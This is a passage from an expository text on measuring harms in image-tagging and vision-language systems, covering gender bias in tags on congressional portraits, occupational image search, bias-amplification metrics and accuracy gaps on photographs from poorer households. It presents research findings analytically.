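Auditors who see only the output can't be sure that a tag has been deleted. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues ran the same 597 portraits through five commercial taggers in 2018 and 2021. By 2021, Amazon's tagger had stopped applying *afro hairstyle*, and Google's had started applying *cornrows*. They suggest that Amazon may have dropped its tag because of the association with race, but warn that a tag missing from these results may still be in the vocabulary and appear on other pictures. If Amazon did drop the tag, a count of zero could mean that the company had avoided a stereotype or erased a hairstyle that matters to many Black people.

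The results of WIRED's 2018 test of Google Photos were similarly hard to interpret. A search for "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men, and "African american" returned a grazing antelope. This can be read as the app failing to recognise a group, or as it rightly not inferring race from appearance.

Katzman and colleagues explain this as a conflict between remedies. The obvious way to stop reifying groups is to remove the tags that name them, as some vendors have done with gender, but the obvious way to stop erasing groups is to include those tags and apply them correctly. Naming a group can bring recognition of injustices it has suffered or, for a group such as men, draw attention to its privilege. But a group tag also exposes people to surveillance and violence. Developers could try to prevent stereotyping by forcing a tagger to give Black and white football players similar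 tags, but that may deny the part race has played in the players' lives.

Another problem with forbidding a kind of image is that somebody has to find the images first, usually with another computer vision system that makes its own errors. When the blogging platform Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities. A count of the adult images still on the site would not have included the wrongly removed posts, so it could have fallen steadily while the ban was erasing these groups.

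### Social media and alt text

Katzman and colleagues suggest that a tagger's intended use can partly settle such conflicts. Developers of a tagger for social media might delete tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people, while developers of alt text for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than applying some wrong tags. They cite *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021), which compares the alt text policies of Facebook and two museums.

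Facebook's policy does not fit the suggestion well, because its tool writes alt text for a social media platform. The company started with the 200 concepts that people most often picked out as prominent in a sample of photographs, and deleted 103 of them. As with ImageNet, the reasons varied. Facebook left out gender because it considered gender too personal and complex to read from a photograph, *young* because its meaning depends on context, and *landmark* because it was hard for algorithms to learn. For the remaining 97 concepts, it required about 80 per cent confidence, and up to 98 per cent for a few sensitive ones. Its researchers cited the gorilla incident to justify this caution. Blind users can't check a tag against the picture, so they may believe a false one and embarrass themselves by repeating it.

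The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York takes nearly the opposite position. In its guidelines, the museum advises that blind visitors should generally get whatever information sighted visitors can see, including skin tone and physical disabilities, and warns that trying to be tactful tends to remove information. The museum has an easier task, since its staff write the descriptions by hand and can check facts about the people shown. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing how tags will be used settles less than Katzman and colleagues hope. Blind users lose more information than sighted users when a tag is missing, but a wrong tag also misleads them more.

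One compromise is to describe appearance and leave identity to the reader. Hanley and colleagues report that 24 of the 25 screen-reader users interviewed by Bennett and colleagues thought this more respectful. But it doesn't remove the conflict, because if the alt text consists of *person* and *red nail polish*, the reader may take the polish as a sign of gender, and the description helps to reify gender without naming it.

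Whether *wheelchair* is a suitable tag depends on the picture, even though a tagger can probably recognise wheelchairs reliably and people agree on what they are. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, considers a wheelchair critical to some pictures and of no particular interest in others. Mentioning it where it is irrelevant can draw unwanted attention to a person's disability, and leaving it out where it matters can erase that disability. A list that forbids or allows the tag for every picture will therefore be wrong about some of them.

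## Tags on photographs of members of Congress and other gaps in frequency

Checking tags against a forbidden list can't reveal a pattern made up of acceptable tags, such as *official* for a congressman and *black hair* for a congresswoman. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues looked for such patterns in the tags that image recognition systems, mainly Google Cloud Vision, gave to pictures of American politicians.

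### Portraits and tweets

The images came from two collections. One held the official portraits of members of the 115th Congress, which sat from 2017 to 2019. Nearly all the portraits show one person in business clothes, facing the camera in front of a plain background. All the sitters have the same job, so a difference in occupation can't explain any difference between the tags for men and women. The other collection held 198,170 images that the same politicians posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018, and these are far more varied.

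To find out whether Google's tags were correct, the researchers hired online workers to check 9,250 of the tweeted images. Each worker saw 30 images, each with five possible tags. Google had applied some of these tags with at least 75 per cent confidence, and the rest were random tags from other images. At least three workers judged each image. The workers mostly accepted Google's tags and rejected the random ones, so the service was usually right about what it tagged.

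Three of the researchers then sorted the tags on the portraits by topic. They estimated how many tags on each topic a portrait received, controlling for the member's party, race and age. They also recorded how often the service detected the people in both collections.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Tags for occupation, per portrait | 3 | 4.7 |
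| People detected in the portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| People detected in the tweeted images | 25.8% | 45.3% |

The women's portraits received about three times as many tags for physical traits as the men's, and the men's received about one and a half times as many for occupation. The detection rates come from a separate part of Google's service, which located people in a picture and at that time marked them as men or women. These rates measure performance because they compare the people the service found with the people actually in the picture. The service hardly ever reported a man or woman whom human viewers did not see.

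The individual tags also differed in tone. Google tagged Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard as a *television presenter* with *black hair*, and Senator Steve Daines as an *official*, *businessperson* and *spokesperson*. *Television presenter* was the only occupation it applied more often to women than to men. It also tagged some of the women as *girl*, while it tagged the men as *gentleman*.

Schwemmer and colleagues repeated the portrait test on two other services. Amazon's tagged men *attorney* and *executive*, and tagged women *teen*, *girl* and *kid*, though the youngest person in the collection was 34. Microsoft's applied *cake* and *kitchen* to portraits of women that contained neither. Those two tags are errors, and an auditor could find them by checking tags one at a time. Most of Google's tags were not errors, so the case against them has to depend on comparing how often women and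 men received them.

### Correct tags at unequal rates

The standard that Schwemmer and colleagues apply is conditional demographic parity. A tagger meets it if, among images with the same content, it applies a tag equally often to each group:

P(tag | woman, content) = P(tag | man, content)

Suits make a simple example. Suppose an auditor has 100 portraits of women and 100 of men, and 60 people in each group are wearing a suit. The tagger applies *suit* to 18 of the women and 48 of the men, all of whom are wearing one. Every one of the 66 tags is correct. But among people in suits, the difference is large:

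48/60 − 18/60 = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

A tagger can learn to do this from its training data. If most suits in the data are on men, long hair becomes evidence against *suit*, and the tagger leaves the word out even when the suit is clearly visible.

The calculation is the same as for the performance gap in the hospital example, but here an omission may not be a mistake. Nobody expects a tagger to name everything in a picture, and a portrait may be well described without the tag *suit*. Which of two of the five approaches the auditor has used therefore depends partly on what the auditor thinks tags are for. The metric measures performance if the auditor treats missing tags as errors, or distribution if the auditor treats them as a choice of emphasis.

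The comparison also depends on which content the auditor holds constant. Google applied the tag *hairstyle* to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. Schwemmer and colleagues checked the portraits and found that 2 per cent of the women had no visible hair, because of hats, while 3 per cent of the men were completely bald and another 7 per cent partly bald. Women were therefore at most 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap. But no congressman in the collection had long hair. If long hair prompts the tag, there are no men to compare the women with, and the portraits can't show whether the tagger would have applied *hairstyle* to a man with long hair.

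Conditional parity is only as reliable as the judgement about what the pictures contain, which is a problem for the tag *smile*. Google applied it to more than 90 per cent of the congresswomen and fewer than 25 per cent of the congressmen, while the researchers counted 91 per cent of the women and 86 per cent of the men as smiling. They advise against relying on this apparently severe violation of parity, because many of the expressions were borderline and people disagree about what counts as a smile.

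The difficulty is greater for the tweets because their content varies so much. Google applied the tag *girl* to about 5 per cent of the images that congresswomen posted and 1.5 per cent of those that congressmen posted. It had also applied the tag to the official portraits of adult women, so some of the difference may come from congresswomen posting pictures of themselves rather than more pictures of children.

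### Three harms in one gap

Katzman and colleagues cite this study as an example of stereotyping. Schwemmer and colleagues write that the tags reinforce gender stereotypes, but also that the tags carry lower social status and that the omissions affect the visibility of women. The last two concerns are close to demeaning and erasing. Schwemmer and colleagues explained their motives at some length, and their explanation covers three of the four harms.

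Women received more tags for their bodies and men more for their jobs. Stereotyping is probably the best description of this pattern, since it matches an old belief about what is worth noticing in women and men. But the men also received more tags for clothing, which does not fit well with a belief that appearance matters more in women. The pattern seems to concern women's faces and hair rather than their clothes. An auditor could test the stereotyping interpretation by listing in advance the tags that the stereotype covers and some that it does not, such as *flag* and *wall*. A difference between women and men only in the tags on the first list would favour stereotyping, as would evidence that people who see the tags recognise a stereotype in them.

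To support the charge of demeaning, the auditor needs to know the prestige of the occupational tags as well as their number. People could rate each tag's prestige without seeing the photograph it came from. Suppose men and women each received four such tags, but the women's tags, like *television presenter*, scored lower than the men's. There would be no gap in frequency, but the case for demeaning would be stronger than before. It would also help to know whether the service tags middle-aged men as *boy*. If it does so as often as it tags women as *girl*, it may just be bad at estimating age.

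Erasing is harder to detect from averages. A mean of three occupational tags could result from every woman receiving three, or from half of the women receiving six and the other half none, and only the second case leaves some women without an occupational tag. Even three tags might not include the one that matters, because the tagger could label a congresswoman a *television presenter* and omit her actual occupation. The relevant count is therefore the number of portraits with no tag indicating public office.

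It is also unclear whether omitting a tag for a woman's office erases women, since a seat in Congress is not part of what makes someone a woman. The case for calling it erasure is stronger if the omission hides women in politics as a group, for example because a search for *official* returns almost only men. The gap in detection is a more direct case of erasure, since the service failed to recognise women as people in the picture.

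### From the tag back to the person

A search for *official* turns the comparison around. Schwemmer and colleagues started from the person and asked which tags appeared. Someone who searches a photo library starts from the word and sees which people appear. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule:

P(woman | tag) = P(tag | woman) × P(woman) / P(tag)

Suppose a library holds 25 portraits of women and 100 of men, and the tagger applies *official* to 40 per cent of each group. The gap in tagging rates is zero, but a search for that tag returns 10 women and 40 men, so women make up 20 per cent of the results.

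For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. They had three online workers record the apparent gender of the people in each image. They dropped occupations for which they couldn't count men and women reliably, such as firefighter, because many of the pictures were dark silhouettes. For each of the remaining 45, they compared the share of women in the results with the share of women among American workers in that job.

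In the results for "CEO", 11 per cent of the people were women, against 27 per cent of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). That single shortfall could have arisen in two ways. Google might show too few women in every job, or it might exaggerate whatever imbalance a job already has. With 45 occupations, Kay and colleagues could separate the two patterns:

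- If women are missing in general, they should fall short even in a job that employs equal numbers of women and men. In such a job, the results would contain about 45 per cent women.
- If the results exaggerate stereotypes, jobs dominated by men should look even more male and jobs dominated by women even more female. A curve with this shape fitted the data somewhat better than one without it, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

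A general shortage of women is closer to erasing, while exaggerating a job's existing gender imbalance is closer to stereotyping. The two effects add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel in female-dominated ones. This is a rare case where more data of the same kind helps to tell harms apart without asking about anyone's intentions. Neither pattern is conclusive alone, since a general shortage of women at work could also reflect the stereotype that work is for men.

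Kay and colleagues also found that many of the female construction workers in the pictures were sexualised caricatures who had almost certainly never done the job. They call this the "sexy construction worker problem". If Google removed these pictures, the results would demean women less, but the share of women would fall, so the results would score worse on a metric for under-representation.

The share of women in the results people see seems to influence their beliefs a little. Participants first estimated, quite accurately, the percentage of women in various jobs. Two weeks later they saw results in which the researchers had altered the balance of men and women, and their new estimates moved by about 7 per cent towards the altered figures. This gives some reason to care about the share, though the experiment measured opinions only immediately after exposure.

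### Compared with what?

Some people defend equal shares as the reference for under-representation, and others defend employment statistics. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with employment using 2020 workforce figures. In a field with 50 per cent women, image searches would show 42 per cent women. The two references agree in such a field, since both are 50 per cent, but they differ in most jobs.

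Even when image results are compared with a single reference, the conclusion can depend on which summary statistic is used. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* found in 2018 that men were over-represented in the results for a majority of the jobs it examined. HR Dive pointed out that, in the same research, one gender held at least 80 per cent of the positions in 38 per cent of the jobs but predominated in only 21 per cent of the image searches. By that measure, the results were less segregated by gender than the workforce.

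Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, applied both references to images of politicians. In August 2023 they ran Google image searches for the legislatures of 56 countries, using connections located in each country. Women made up on average 29.2 per cent of the people in each image for lower or single chambers and 28.1 per cent for upper chambers. Both figures are more than 20 percentage points below equal shares but slightly above the global average for women in parliament, 26.7 per cent.

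Individual chambers varied considerably around the averages. Women's share of the results was significantly lower than their share of seats for 20 of the 84 chambers and significantly higher for 21. The two shares did not differ significantly for the US House of Representatives, but women's share of the results was 5.8 points too low for the Senate. Rohrbach and colleagues counted the women with Amazon's face analysis, which sorts people into male and female by appearance. The audit of under-representation therefore relied on a tool that reifies gender, and any unevenness in the accuracy of its gender tags would also affect the count.

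They argue that results showing a smaller share of women than the actual membership are inaccurate. Results showing less than half may be accurate when women hold fewer than half the seats, but they help to maintain the impression that politics belongs to men. To test that concern, they showed British and American participants invented search results with one woman for every nine men. These participants underestimated the share of women in the lower chamber by about 11 percentage points, while those who saw equal numbers were right on average. The skewed page was more extreme than the typical real one, so the experiment shows that such results can mislead people but doesn't measure how far Google's did.

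For a tagger, the choice probably depends on the use, which doesn't change the count of women in the pictures. A journalist who wants to know what a parliament looks like needs pictures that reflect its actual membership. A publisher illustrating a school careers guide might reasonably want equal shares, because the guide is about jobs its readers could do.

### Bias amplification

A third possible reference is the tagger's own training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, asked whether models make the associations in their data stronger, which they called bias amplification. One of their datasets, imSitu, labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For an output *o*, such as cooking, and a group *g*, they define a bias score:

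b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images with output o and group g, and the sum runs over all groups. In imSitu, women were 66 per cent of the people cooking, so b(cooking, woman) was 0.66. It rose to 0.84 in the output of a model trained on these images.

To summarise many activities, they take the pairs in which a group has more than its equal share of the training images, and average the change:

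mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b(o, g) in the output − b(o, g) in the training data]

|O| is the number of outputs. Three activities for which they report both figures give a small worked example:

| Activity and majority group | Training data | Model output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, women | 0.660 | 0.840 | 0.180 |
| Serving, women | 0.598 | 0.878 | 0.280 |
| Tuning, men | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.122 |

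The mean for these three striking examples is 0.582/3 = 0.194. The mean over all 212 activities was only 0.050, and more than half of them showed no amplification.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in this calculation. The first is that it doesn't account for groups of different sizes. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, 56 per cent of the pictures with an oven showed a man, so the 2017 metric treats ovens as associated with men. But COCO has about two and a half times as many pictures of men as of women, so 56 per cent is below men's overall share, and ovens are actually associated with women. The model strengthened this association by cutting the men's share by 10 points, but the metric recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

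A second fault is that the metric does not distinguish between two kinds of error. Men were 70 per cent of the people pictured with keyboards in COCO and 83 per cent in the model's output. The model might have wrongly added the tag *keyboard* to pictures of men, or wrongly tagged people with keyboards as men. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two errors, they found that the model applied *keyboard* to pictures of men less often than it should have. The error came from the gender tags, since the model tagged 78 per cent of the people with keyboards as men.

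Their directional metric therefore has two versions. To find out whether a person's group affects a tag, one calculates for each group *a* and tag *t*:

Δ = P(tagger applies *t* | *a*) − P(*t* is correct | *a*)

If the group and the tag occur together in the training data more often than chance would predict, Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise the metric reverses the sign, so that a further fall in a weak association also counts as amplification. The score is the average over all pairs. The other version swaps the roles of group and tag. It compares how often the tagger applies the group tag to images where *t* is correct with how often the group actually appears in those images.

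Suppose 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men in a dataset are painting. A tagger applies *painting* to 36 of the women and 6 of the men. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. For men, it is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, which counts as 0.10 because men paint less often than average. The score is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125.

The two versions match the two ways of stereotyping that Katzman and colleagues describe, in which an object makes a group tag more likely or a person's appearance makes some other tag more likely. The two versions also need different fixes. A developer can eliminate errors in gender tags by removing those tags, but this doesn't stop a tagger from adding "oven" to pictures of women where there is no oven.

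### A change is not a harm

Amplification measures how far a tagger's output has moved from its data, whichever tags are involved. As with a plain gap in frequency, the harm depends on the tags and the groups, so a score of 0.125 could indicate stereotyping for *nurse* and demeaning for *beautiful*.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) cautions that a model with zero amplification may still make biased predictions, because it has only avoided adding to the bias in the data. For example, if 3 per cent of the training photographs of Black people carry a racist tag, a tagger that applies the tag to 3 per cent of new photographs of Black people has not amplified the bias. Any tagger that reproduces its training labels perfectly will score zero, however skewed or insulting the labels are.

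Zhao and colleagues' remedy has the same limit. They adjusted the model's output so that the gender balance for each activity moved back towards the balance in the training data. On COCO this cut amplification by almost half, from 0.040 to 0.021, with little loss of accuracy. If it had worked perfectly for cooking, women would still have been 66 per cent of the cooks. Wang and Russakovsky later reduced the COCO figure to 0.001 just by changing the confidence threshold for *man* so that the model applied the tag as often as it appeared in the data. Such a small technical change is unlikely to have removed nearly all of a social harm.

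The choice of reference returns here, because a researcher can replace the training data with something else. Wang and Russakovsky did this for FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, by having it choose pronouns for people in various occupations. They kept the model's answers the same and changed only the reference:

| Reference for the pronouns *he* and *she* | Amplification |
|---|---|
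| Equal shares | 0.137 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US employment statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The model made the imbalance worse when measured against equal shares, but milder when measured against employment statistics. The paper warns that the negative score does not mean the model is fair, since it still favoured *he* overall. The errors in the two directions happened to cancel in the average.

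*DPA* (2024), which proposes a replacement for the directional metric, found in simulations that the score stays at zero whenever the training data is balanced, whatever the model does. Suppose *nurse* is correct for 30 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, and the tagger applies it to 50 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men. Δ is 0.20 for women and −0.20 for men. Neither group has a positive association with the tag in the data, so the formula reverses both signs, and the sum is still zero. A developer who had balanced the training images would therefore get a perfect score for this tagger, even though it stereotypes women as nurses.

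### What later systems do

The Congress study describes services from before late 2020, and Zhao and colleagues' models are older. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the portrait test on newer taggers. The test can't be repeated in full because Google has since removed the gender tags that the detection figures relied on.

Vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them in sentences, can now do much of a tagger's work. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four open models on pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When the prompt asked what the person was doing, models from the Qwen and InternVL families almost always avoided gender, with descriptions such as "the person is arranging flowers". Counting gendered words in those descriptions would have turned up almost none.

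The results changed when the prompt asked the models to guess between male and female, a question that itself reifies gender. All four answered *male* for every picture of a firefighter, which fits the stereotype. But they also tended to answer *male* for florists, sometimes after noting that the job is associated with women. They consistently answered *female* only for makeup artists. A model that only repeated stereotypes about jobs would answer *female* for florists too, so these models seem to be treating men as the default, which is closer to erasing women.

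Longer descriptions have not removed the gaps, even though a system that can mention more has less need to choose between a person's hair and their job. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) found that gender bias rose as captions became more detailed. As in the suit comparison, it measured how often captions mentioned an object that was in the picture. For handbags, ordinary captions showed almost no difference between women and men, but the more detailed captions from ShareGPT4V mentioned them more reliably in pictures of men. Perhaps a handbag seems more worth mentioning when a man carries it. If so, a gap that runs against the stereotype of handbags as women's items could still result from that stereotype.

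Image generators, like image search, start from a word. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0 per cent of the images for male-stereotyped professions and 22.5 per cent for female-stereotyped ones, a wider split than in employment data. For professions without a stereotype, the figure was 68.3 per cent. Generated images therefore show both patterns that Kay and colleagues separated, exaggerated stereotypes and a general shortage of women, and show them more strongly. The models varied widely, from 46.7 to 73.3 per cent men overall. The best one showed weaker stereotypes than the employment data and came close to equal numbers, which a reader who wanted pictures to match the workforce could call an error.

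Small changes in wording can alter the result. By 2022, a Google search for "CEO" returned men and women in proportions that matched current statistics, according to the University of Washington, but adding "United States" returned fewer women. Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, found that adding a country to a profession had similar effects on Baidu, Naver and Yandex. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used an automated search to find such wordings for image generators. The prompt "artist" produced 58 per cent men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79 per cent, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84 per cent women. Women seem only mildly underrepresented under the plain prompt, but the longer prompts produce the same contrast between work and looks that Schwemmer and colleagues found in the portraits.

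## Household objects from poorer countries and gaps in accuracy

The tags on the congressional portraits were mostly correct, whereas accuracy metrics measure wrong or missing tags. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, used such a metric to test whether taggers recognise the contents of poor homes as well as those of rich ones. In Katzman and colleagues' table, this kind of comparison is an example of erasing. DeVries and colleagues had the more practical concern that photo albums, image search and aids for people with impaired sight should be equally useful everywhere.

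### Six systems and 264 homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs showing how people live at different income levels. The version that DeVries and colleagues used covers 264 homes in 54 countries and gives each household's monthly income in dollars, adjusted for local prices. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 photographs in 117 classes, including toothbrushes, stoves and roofs.

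In February 2019 they ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and through a sixth model trained only on public data. Annotators in the United States saw each photograph and its label, and judged whether any of a system's top five tags matched the label:

accuracy = photographs with at least one matching tag in the top five / all photographs

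All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

Poor homes are more common in some countries than in others, so differences between countries might explain the gap in accuracy by income. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries can't explain the whole gap.

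They suggest two causes, both in the training data. Popular image collections contain far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations. Researchers also built most collections by searching the web for English words, which misses pictures tagged in other languages. Even words with exact translations can bring up different pictures. For example, searching Flickr for "wedding" in English and Hindi returned visibly different scenes. Poorer homes are therefore under-represented in the data, which may explain the low accuracy but doesn't show what harm the low accuracy does.

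### Soap that looks like food

One of the photographs shows soap in a Nepali household with an income of $288 a month. All six systems tagged it *food*. Microsoft's also added *cheese* and *bread*, Amazon's *burger*, IBM's *turmeric* and Google's *spam*. None of them returned *soap* or anything to do with washing.

The systems did better on soap from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, though by less than one might expect. IBM's tags included *soap dispenser*, a clear match. Microsoft's included *toilet* and *sink*, and Amazon's included *sink* and *bottle*. A strict annotator would give Microsoft and Amazon a zero here, the same score as for the soap from Nepal. But the errors are not equally bad, because a blind person looking for soap could make some use of *sink*, whereas *cheese* might lead them to try to eat the soap.

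The tags for the Nepali soap clearly misrepresent it. They are harder to call demeaning, because bread and cheese are respectable things to have in a kitchen. Soap also isn't part of what makes someone Nepali, which counts against calling the error erasure. The remaining harm is a failure of service, because the taggers work less well for this household than for the British one.

### Three failures with the same score

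Other mistakes would be more troubling. Suppose a photograph shows the straw mat on which a family sleeps, and its label is *bed*. Three taggers return different tags:

- *floor*, *wall* and *indoors*, which leave out the mat altogether
- *object* and *material*, which are true of the mat and of nearly everything else
- *trash* and *debris*

Omitting the mat, giving it a generic tag and tagging it *trash* all score zero. Omitting it suggests erasing if the same tagger reliably mentions beds in richer homes and the mat belongs to a way of life that the family's group regards as its own. A generic tag suggests erasing more strongly when the tagger has precise words for the equivalent objects elsewhere. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes generic labels among the ways a system can erase people. The tag *trash* misrepresents the mat and demeans the family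 by implying that their bed is rubbish.

An auditor can recover these differences by sorting the failures. Every photograph without a matching tag has some kind of failure *k*, so the gap in accuracy is the sum of the gaps in each kind:

accuracy gap = Σ [P(*k* | poorer home) − P(*k* | richer home)]

In this invented example, taggers A and B perform identically on richer homes and have the same gap of 10 points:

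| Outcome per 100 photographs | Richer homes, both taggers | Poorer homes, tagger A | Poorer homes, tagger B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching tag | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| No useful tag | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only a generic tag | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A wrong tag, not insulting | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| A wrong and belittling tag | 0 | 0 | 9 |

All ten of tagger A's extra failures are generic tags, which suggests erasing, while nine of tagger B's are insults. DeVries and colleagues report only the equivalent of the top row. That was enough for their purpose, because either tagger gives users poor service.

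Poor service can also be the only harm. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from erasure, though they observe that the two often occur together, as when a language tool works badly on African-American English. The erasure in that case depends on an existing prejudice against the dialect. No such prejudice is involved when a tagger misses a pen in a badly lit room.

Bad lighting is part of the problem. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, had annotators record how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs differed from typical pictures of the same object. The errors that most affected poorer homes were associated with unusual textures, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. If a tagger misses pens equally often in equally dark rooms in rich homes, its errors probably convey nothing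 about poor people. An auditor could test the effect of lighting by brightening the photographs and checking whether the gap shrinks. Gustafson and colleagues also found that training a model to rely less on texture raised its accuracy on low-income photographs with unusual textures by 4.1 per cent.

### A clay pot filed under "refrigerator"

Some apparent tagging errors come from the labels. DeVries and colleagues mention that Dollar Street names some objects by their use, so photographs labelled "refrigerator" from poorer homes may show pots that people use to keep things cool. The tag *clay pot* describes such a photograph well, but an annotator who has to match the tag with "refrigerator" may well mark it wrong.

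Suppose 20 photographs from poorer homes are labelled "refrigerator", of which 12 show electric refrigerators and eight show clay pots. A tagger that names all 20 objects correctly scores 60 per cent, because "clay pot" does not match the label. In richer homes, all 20 photographs show electric refrigerators, and the tagger scores 100 per cent. The metric therefore shows a gap of 40 points, although the tagger has made no mistakes.

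Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, estimate that 38.25 per cent of labels in a larger version of Dollar Street don't match the object in the picture. The estimate is rough. One AI model captioned each photograph, a second extracted the object's name from the caption, and a third compared that name with the label. If the captioning model misread objects in poor homes, as taggers do, some correct labels would have been counted as mismatches. The researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand. They also had 21 people in seven countries check descriptions of what the objects are for, but not the names used in the estimate.

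People dispute fewer of the labels. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators rejected 18.1 per cent of those they saw. Unfamiliarity with local objects doesn't seem to explain the disputes. When the researchers showed the disputed photographs to 79 more people from six countries, those from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1 per cent of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8 per cent. The labels could still be wrong, since people everywhere might agree that a clay pot isn't a refrigerator.

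Gustafson and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped about three times as much for the kinds of object whose appearance varied most with income as for those that varied least. This is consistent with taggers being less accurate on unfamiliar-looking objects, but also with a problem with the labels, because a class that contains both refrigerators and clay pots will vary a lot in appearance.

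### Naming objects by what they are for

Nwatu and colleagues propose to make the function explicit. Their *Culture Affordance Atlas*, named after affordances (the actions that an object makes possible), sorts 288 objects from Dollar Street under 46 functions. A Western bed, a Nepali charpai (a light bed with a woven surface) and a Malawian straw mat all come under sleeping. One object can have several functions. Charcoal, for example, appears as cooking fuel in Togo and as toothpaste in Malawi. Each of the 367 object–function pairings has at least one published source, usually an ethnography.

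They tested the idea on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each of 270 topics they searched all the photographs, once with the topic's name and once with a description of its function. For *dishwasher*, the description was "an object that cleans dishes and utensils". If Dollar Street had *N* photographs under a topic, they kept the *N* best matches and calculated:

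recall = photographs in the top *N* that belong to the topic / *N*

Recall was higher for photographs from the richer half of homes when the names were used. Using the functions instead reduced that difference by a median of 6 points, and by 11 points on a newer model, SigLIP 2.

Overall recall fell, however. When the text described something that cleans dishes, CLIP often retrieved images of plates and cutlery. A gap can narrow this way without helping anyone. If recall falls from 60 to 50 per cent for richer homes and from 40 to 36 per cent for poorer ones, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but results are worse for both groups. Nwatu and colleagues got better results by combining an object's name and function, as in "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". Recall then improved markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones.

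Labelling by function makes a remaining gap easier to interpret, since a search for things that keep food cold can find the clay pot without calling it a refrigerator. But changing the text also changed what CLIP searched for, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing bad labels, so it doesn't establish that bad labels caused 6 points of the original gap.

### The gap in newer models

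Later models are more accurate on Dollar Street, but the gap between high-income and low-income homes remains. Gustafson and colleagues reported that CLIP's accuracy dropped by 25.7 per cent from high-income to low-income homes, when a correct label anywhere in the model's top five answers counted as a success. Most figures since then concern image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for a larger system to use.

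The most relevant figures for today's vision-language models come from *SigLIP 2* (2025), which describes the encoder that Nwatu and colleagues used. The largest difference in accuracy between income levels ranged from about 28 to 33 points across its versions. One version recognised 55.2 per cent of the objects overall, against 52.1 per cent for its predecessor of the same size, but the breakdown by income showed little or no benefit. On a test of gender bias, the predecessor associated random objects with men rather than women more than 85 per cent of the time, while the new version came within about 7 points of an even split. Its developers had filtered the training data to reduce gender bias, which evidently did little to improve accuracy for poor households.

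*DINOv3* (2025) reports results for three encoders trained on images without text:

| Encoder | Low income | High income | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 |

Here the gap does narrow, perhaps because the encoders already recognise about nine in ten objects from rich homes and have little room to improve there. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well models will handle new kinds of pictures, and reports the opposite result on a smaller set of 1,600 photographs. The models the method ranked highest gained more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones.

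A trend is visible only within a single study, so these figures don't show that taggers have got worse since 2019, when the gap was about 10 points. DeVries and colleagues let people decide whether any of five tags was close enough. The later studies convert Dollar Street's labels to a fixed list of classes and score the answers automatically, and some accept only a model's first answer. They also divide incomes differently.

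### Six parts of a claim of erasure

None of these studies defines when a gap in accuracy counts as erasure. Liu and colleagues offer a definition with six parts. Erasure is a *de-emphasis* of some *target* in an *object of analysis*, such as a system's output. To establish it, one compares the output with a better *alternative*, one that does less to reproduce certain *background conditions*, meaning social or historical patterns that ought not to continue. The output and the alternative should reflect the same *base knowledge*, so that nobody blames a system for omitting what it could not be expected to include.

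The main example is a news summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" rather than that "police officers shot and killed him". The article contains the facts for either version, but the first plays down the role of the police, as news reports have often done.

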